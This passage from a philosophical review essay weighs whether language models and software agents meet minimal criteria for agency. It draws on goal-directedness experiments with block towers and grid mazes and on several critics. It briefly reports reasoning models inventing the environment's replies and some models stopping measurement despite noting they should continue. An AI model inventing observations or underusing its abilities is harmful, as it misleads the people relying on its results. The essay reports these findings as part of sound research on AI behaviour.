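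It is more useful to ask whether the results of a system's earlier outputs change its later ones, as they do in the noughts-and-crosses machine Menace. They do in language models and the agents built on them. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* similarly describes language models as adapting through context, unlike robotic grippers that adapt by updating their parameters.

The network and the accumulated text form the system that adapts, since the network alone gives the same probabilities for the same text. A chat assistant loses what it has learned when the conversation ends, unless something stores it, whereas a software agent can save a note about the swapped commands and read it next week.

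A system that can adapt may not do so. In one of Everitt and colleagues' logs, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote that the environment was interfering with its actions and that it would need to measure each block several times to cope, but it then went ahead with the readings it already had. Deciding whether a particular software system counts as an agent therefore requires testing what it does when the effects of its commands change.

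### Whether models use the abilities they have

Everitt and colleagues wanted to separate how goal-directed a model is from how capable it is. A model that builds a poor tower may be bad at measuring, or it may measure well and not bother. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and score it as

(actual result − random result) ÷ (result its abilities allow − random result).

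A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. With four blocks between 5 and 10 cm high, choosing two at random gives an average tower of 15 cm, and choosing perfectly gives 17 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but actually averages 16.2 cm. It beat chance by 1.2 cm when it could have beaten it by 1.8 cm, so its score is 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.67.

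Everitt and colleagues first tested the model on each part of the task separately to find out how well its abilities would allow it to perform. For example, they asked it to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by a builder that made errors of that size but always chose the blocks that seemed best.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four main tasks. In the first, the model had to measure blocks to find the two tallest. In the second, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In the third, it also had to build the towers, while the environment randomly replaced 20% of its commands and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The fourth added measuring to all of this. They used three, four and five blocks and ran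 each task and subtask 30 times.

Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. A single reading of a 10 cm block has a typical error of 1 cm, and averaging four readings halves it, so stopping early made the estimates less accurate. In one run with five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but started building without doing so.

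The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. The score was also distinct from performance. No model was perfect at planning and building together, but two did about as well as their separate abilities allowed. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

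Longer text does not seem to be the main explanation. The Gemini models generally did better when Everitt and colleagues led them through the parts one at a time in a single long conversation than when they faced the undivided task. A competing goal is harder to rule out. Developers may have trained these models to be brief, so a model that stops measuring may be trading accuracy for speed, as people do.

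The scores are also out of date, because developers have released much stronger models since the tests in March and April 2025. The tests excluded models that reason at length before answering, because they often made up the environment's replies. The more important limit for minimal agency is that a system with a low score may still have a goal. A lazy plumber is still an agent, and a thermostat that always uses its one ability would presumably score 1. The scores measure how fully a system pursues a goal that somebody has given it, not whether it can have a goal at all.

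### A map inside the network

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence about what happens inside a model. The researchers had OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square on a grid, one move at a time, with the whole grid in view. They ran the model ten times on each of 300 grids, which were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from empty to maze-like.

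The model made the best available move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which counts against the model having merely learned a habit such as "go right".

Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When the model needed it to open a door, it always collected the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from games and stories that keys lead to progress. To predict its behaviour, an observer therefore has to assume a slightly different goal from the one in its instructions.

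A small second network, trained to identify what was in each square from the model's internal activity, was right about 70% of the time. It usually placed the traveller and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but was worse at finding walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map this network decoded, so many of the failures may come from an inaccurate internal representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of these matches must be coincidence, however, since there are only four possible moves and often two are equally good.

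The experiment does not show that the model uses the map. When Arghal and colleagues altered internal activity at a single layer, at the points where they had read the map, the model's choice of move did not change. It changed only when they altered all layers at once, and only at certain places in the text. A second network can find information that the first contains but does not use, so the experiment leaves open whether the model meets the internal-model condition.

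### The case against agency

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the three conditions for self-maintaining agents to language models and concludes that they are not autonomous agents. A model lacks individuality because its own activity neither produces it nor directly affects it. It does not generate its own norms or goals. It also partly fails the condition of interactional asymmetry, because it is not the origin and sustained source of its exchanges with people.

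They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton" and a library that talks, but they do not consider language models trivial. In their view, ChatGPT can perform tasks with a purposeful structure although it has no purposes. They also think that a person writing with a language model can form intentions partly through the exchange, more so than when using a hammer or a notebook.

The claim about individuality is convincing for all four systems. The claim that a model's activity does not affect it is true of a frozen network, but not of a network in reinforcement learning or a software agent that saves notes for itself. The point about norms depends on the argument from borrowed goals, which is stronger for living agency than for minimal agency. A reader who rejects that argument can agree with Barandiaran and Almendros about what language models lack and still count some software agents as minimal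 agents.

Keshet argues from moral responsibility, which requires an agent to be able to treat an action as its own and stand by it or disown it. This ability requires mental states that are about something for the agent itself, not only for an observer. Keshet holds that language models have no such states. They produce probabilities and draw a word at random, which in Keshet's view does not make them the author of that word.

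If the network gives "right" a probability of 0.8 and "up" a probability of 0.2, drawing one of them at random is no more a choice than the spin of a roulette wheel. But the draw doesn't explain why "right" has a probability of 0.8. If the reason is that such moves led to the goal in training, the results of the output help explain why the network produces it, whatever makes the final draw. Keshet also notes that developers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable word, so whether a system is an agent can hardly depend on the draw.

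Keshet's description of training fits next-word prediction, where the network never continues its own output, but not reinforcement learning, where it has to produce whole answers before anyone can reward them. In any case, toddlers act without being morally responsible, so the argument does not settle the question of minimal agency.

### Prompts and partners

Luciano Floridi has claimed that systems like ChatGPT separate the ability to act from the need to be intelligent. Van Lier replies that such a system does not write a useful text by itself, because a person has to find the right prompt, check the result and correct it. The agent is then the person and the model together, and this agent is still intelligent because the person understands the text.

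This description fits a careful writer using a chat assistant quite well, but it is less plausible for a software agent that runs dozens of commands before anyone reads the result. Employees may also need a manager's request to start a job and approval to finish it, but they still do the work in between.

Dung likewise remarked that ChatGPT acts only when prompted. The remark is now dated, since some newer assistants start tasks without a fresh request. But Ferreira (2026) writes in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that an outside request, event or schedule still activates most of these systems. The difference matters less for minimal agency than it seems, because a person who speaks only when spoken to is still acting when she answers.

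### Thresholds, degrees and attribution

John Symons and Syed Abumusab argued in 2024 that philosophers should stop looking for necessary and sufficient conditions for agency and study it as a matter of degree along several dimensions. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) agree that the usual thresholds are too demanding because they are modeled on adult humans. But they want to keep a threshold because calling something an agent changes how we treat it, for instance whether we trust it as we would a person or rely on it as we would a machine.

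On their account, an agent's actions and the goals it forms always depend partly on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, the range of things it can do, and its environment. Its actions and goals change these in turn. They judged that the language models of 2024 did not yet meet this standard, but that a system that combined a program that stores and retrieves memories with one that uses laboratory tools might.

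Their argument shows that a threshold can be useful, but not that a sharp line exists. They also count made-up answers as a sign that language models are not agents, which seems wrong, because people who confidently misremember things are agents too. Their stress on individual history is more helpful, because it gives a reason to distinguish a software agent with a lasting memory from the identical network that thousands of other users are running at the same time.

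In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle raise the more radical objection that Symons and Abumusab still treat agency as something an individual has. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they hold that agency is a status people give each other, closely tied to whom they hold accountable. They cite an experiment in which some people who had talked to a chatbot described it as an agent and others did not. In some languages, speakers mark the doer of an action with a special ending, so a researcher can hear who counts as an agent and when.

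These findings describe how people use the idea of an agent, but they do not show that people cannot be right or wrong about what counts as one. Whether a program would switch commands if "archive" began to delete files does not depend on who is watching or what language they speak. Timaite and Castelle are more persuasive about the motives for using the word. A company that calls its product an agent may hope that people will blame the product when something goes wrong. Meeting a minimal criterion would not justify that blame, since a system can meet it without being responsible for anything.

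### Two recent lists of requirements

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, complains that researchers now use one word for very different things. At a single conference, one paper used it for a set of language models making medical decisions and another for programs that learn to play hide-and-seek. Bent proposes three minimum requirements:

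- The system has a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, which excludes basic chatbots.
- It pursues goals by planning and carrying out several steps, and adapts those goals to the environment.
- It keeps a representation of the environment that persists between interactions, which excludes a model that treats each input separately.

Systems that pass can then vary in "agenticness" on five scales, including autonomy and learning. Bent avoids the word "agency" because of its philosophical associations.

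Bent's list separates a software agent from the bare network inside it, which is the distinction engineers most need. But it is too strict for a minimal account of agency. Requiring multi-step planning excludes the bacterium and the Q-learning program, and requiring persistent memory would exclude a person with severe amnesia, who can still make a cup of tea. The requirement of a lasting effect is more useful because it focuses on what an output changes beyond the text itself. However, Bent states it in terms of the system's "actions", so it has the same circularity that Barandiaran and colleagues found in older definitions.

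Ferreira's theory, from September 2026, requires an agent to have five elements, each at least in part: lasting commitments, perception of the situation, a judgement of what matters in it, a choice among permitted behaviours, and feedback that leads to revision. A thermostat reacts when the temperature crosses a threshold, but it fails the test because the threshold is fixed, it does not judge what matters, and its response is built in. Ferreira grants that the householder gives it a task by setting the dial, and so calls it a delegated system rather than a delegated agent.

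The boundary is less clear than this verdict suggests because elements can be present "in part." For example, a thermostat could let the room get colder before turning on the heater when electricity is expensive. Its threshold would then depend on the situation, but Ferreira's definition does not specify whether that is enough to count as judging what matters.

The theory's most useful addition is to treat waiting and deliberately doing nothing as behaviours that a system can select. Ferreira imagines an assistant that receives a critical warning from work, a burst of family messages about a school event and an alert that its user has not moved for hours. The assistant may be able to deal with all three and still fail by interrupting at the wrong moment. A minimal account can treat waiting as a selected behaviour without adopting the theory's other four elements. If a software agent holds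 back a message because sending it now would interrupt a meeting, the likely result of sending helps explain why it waits.
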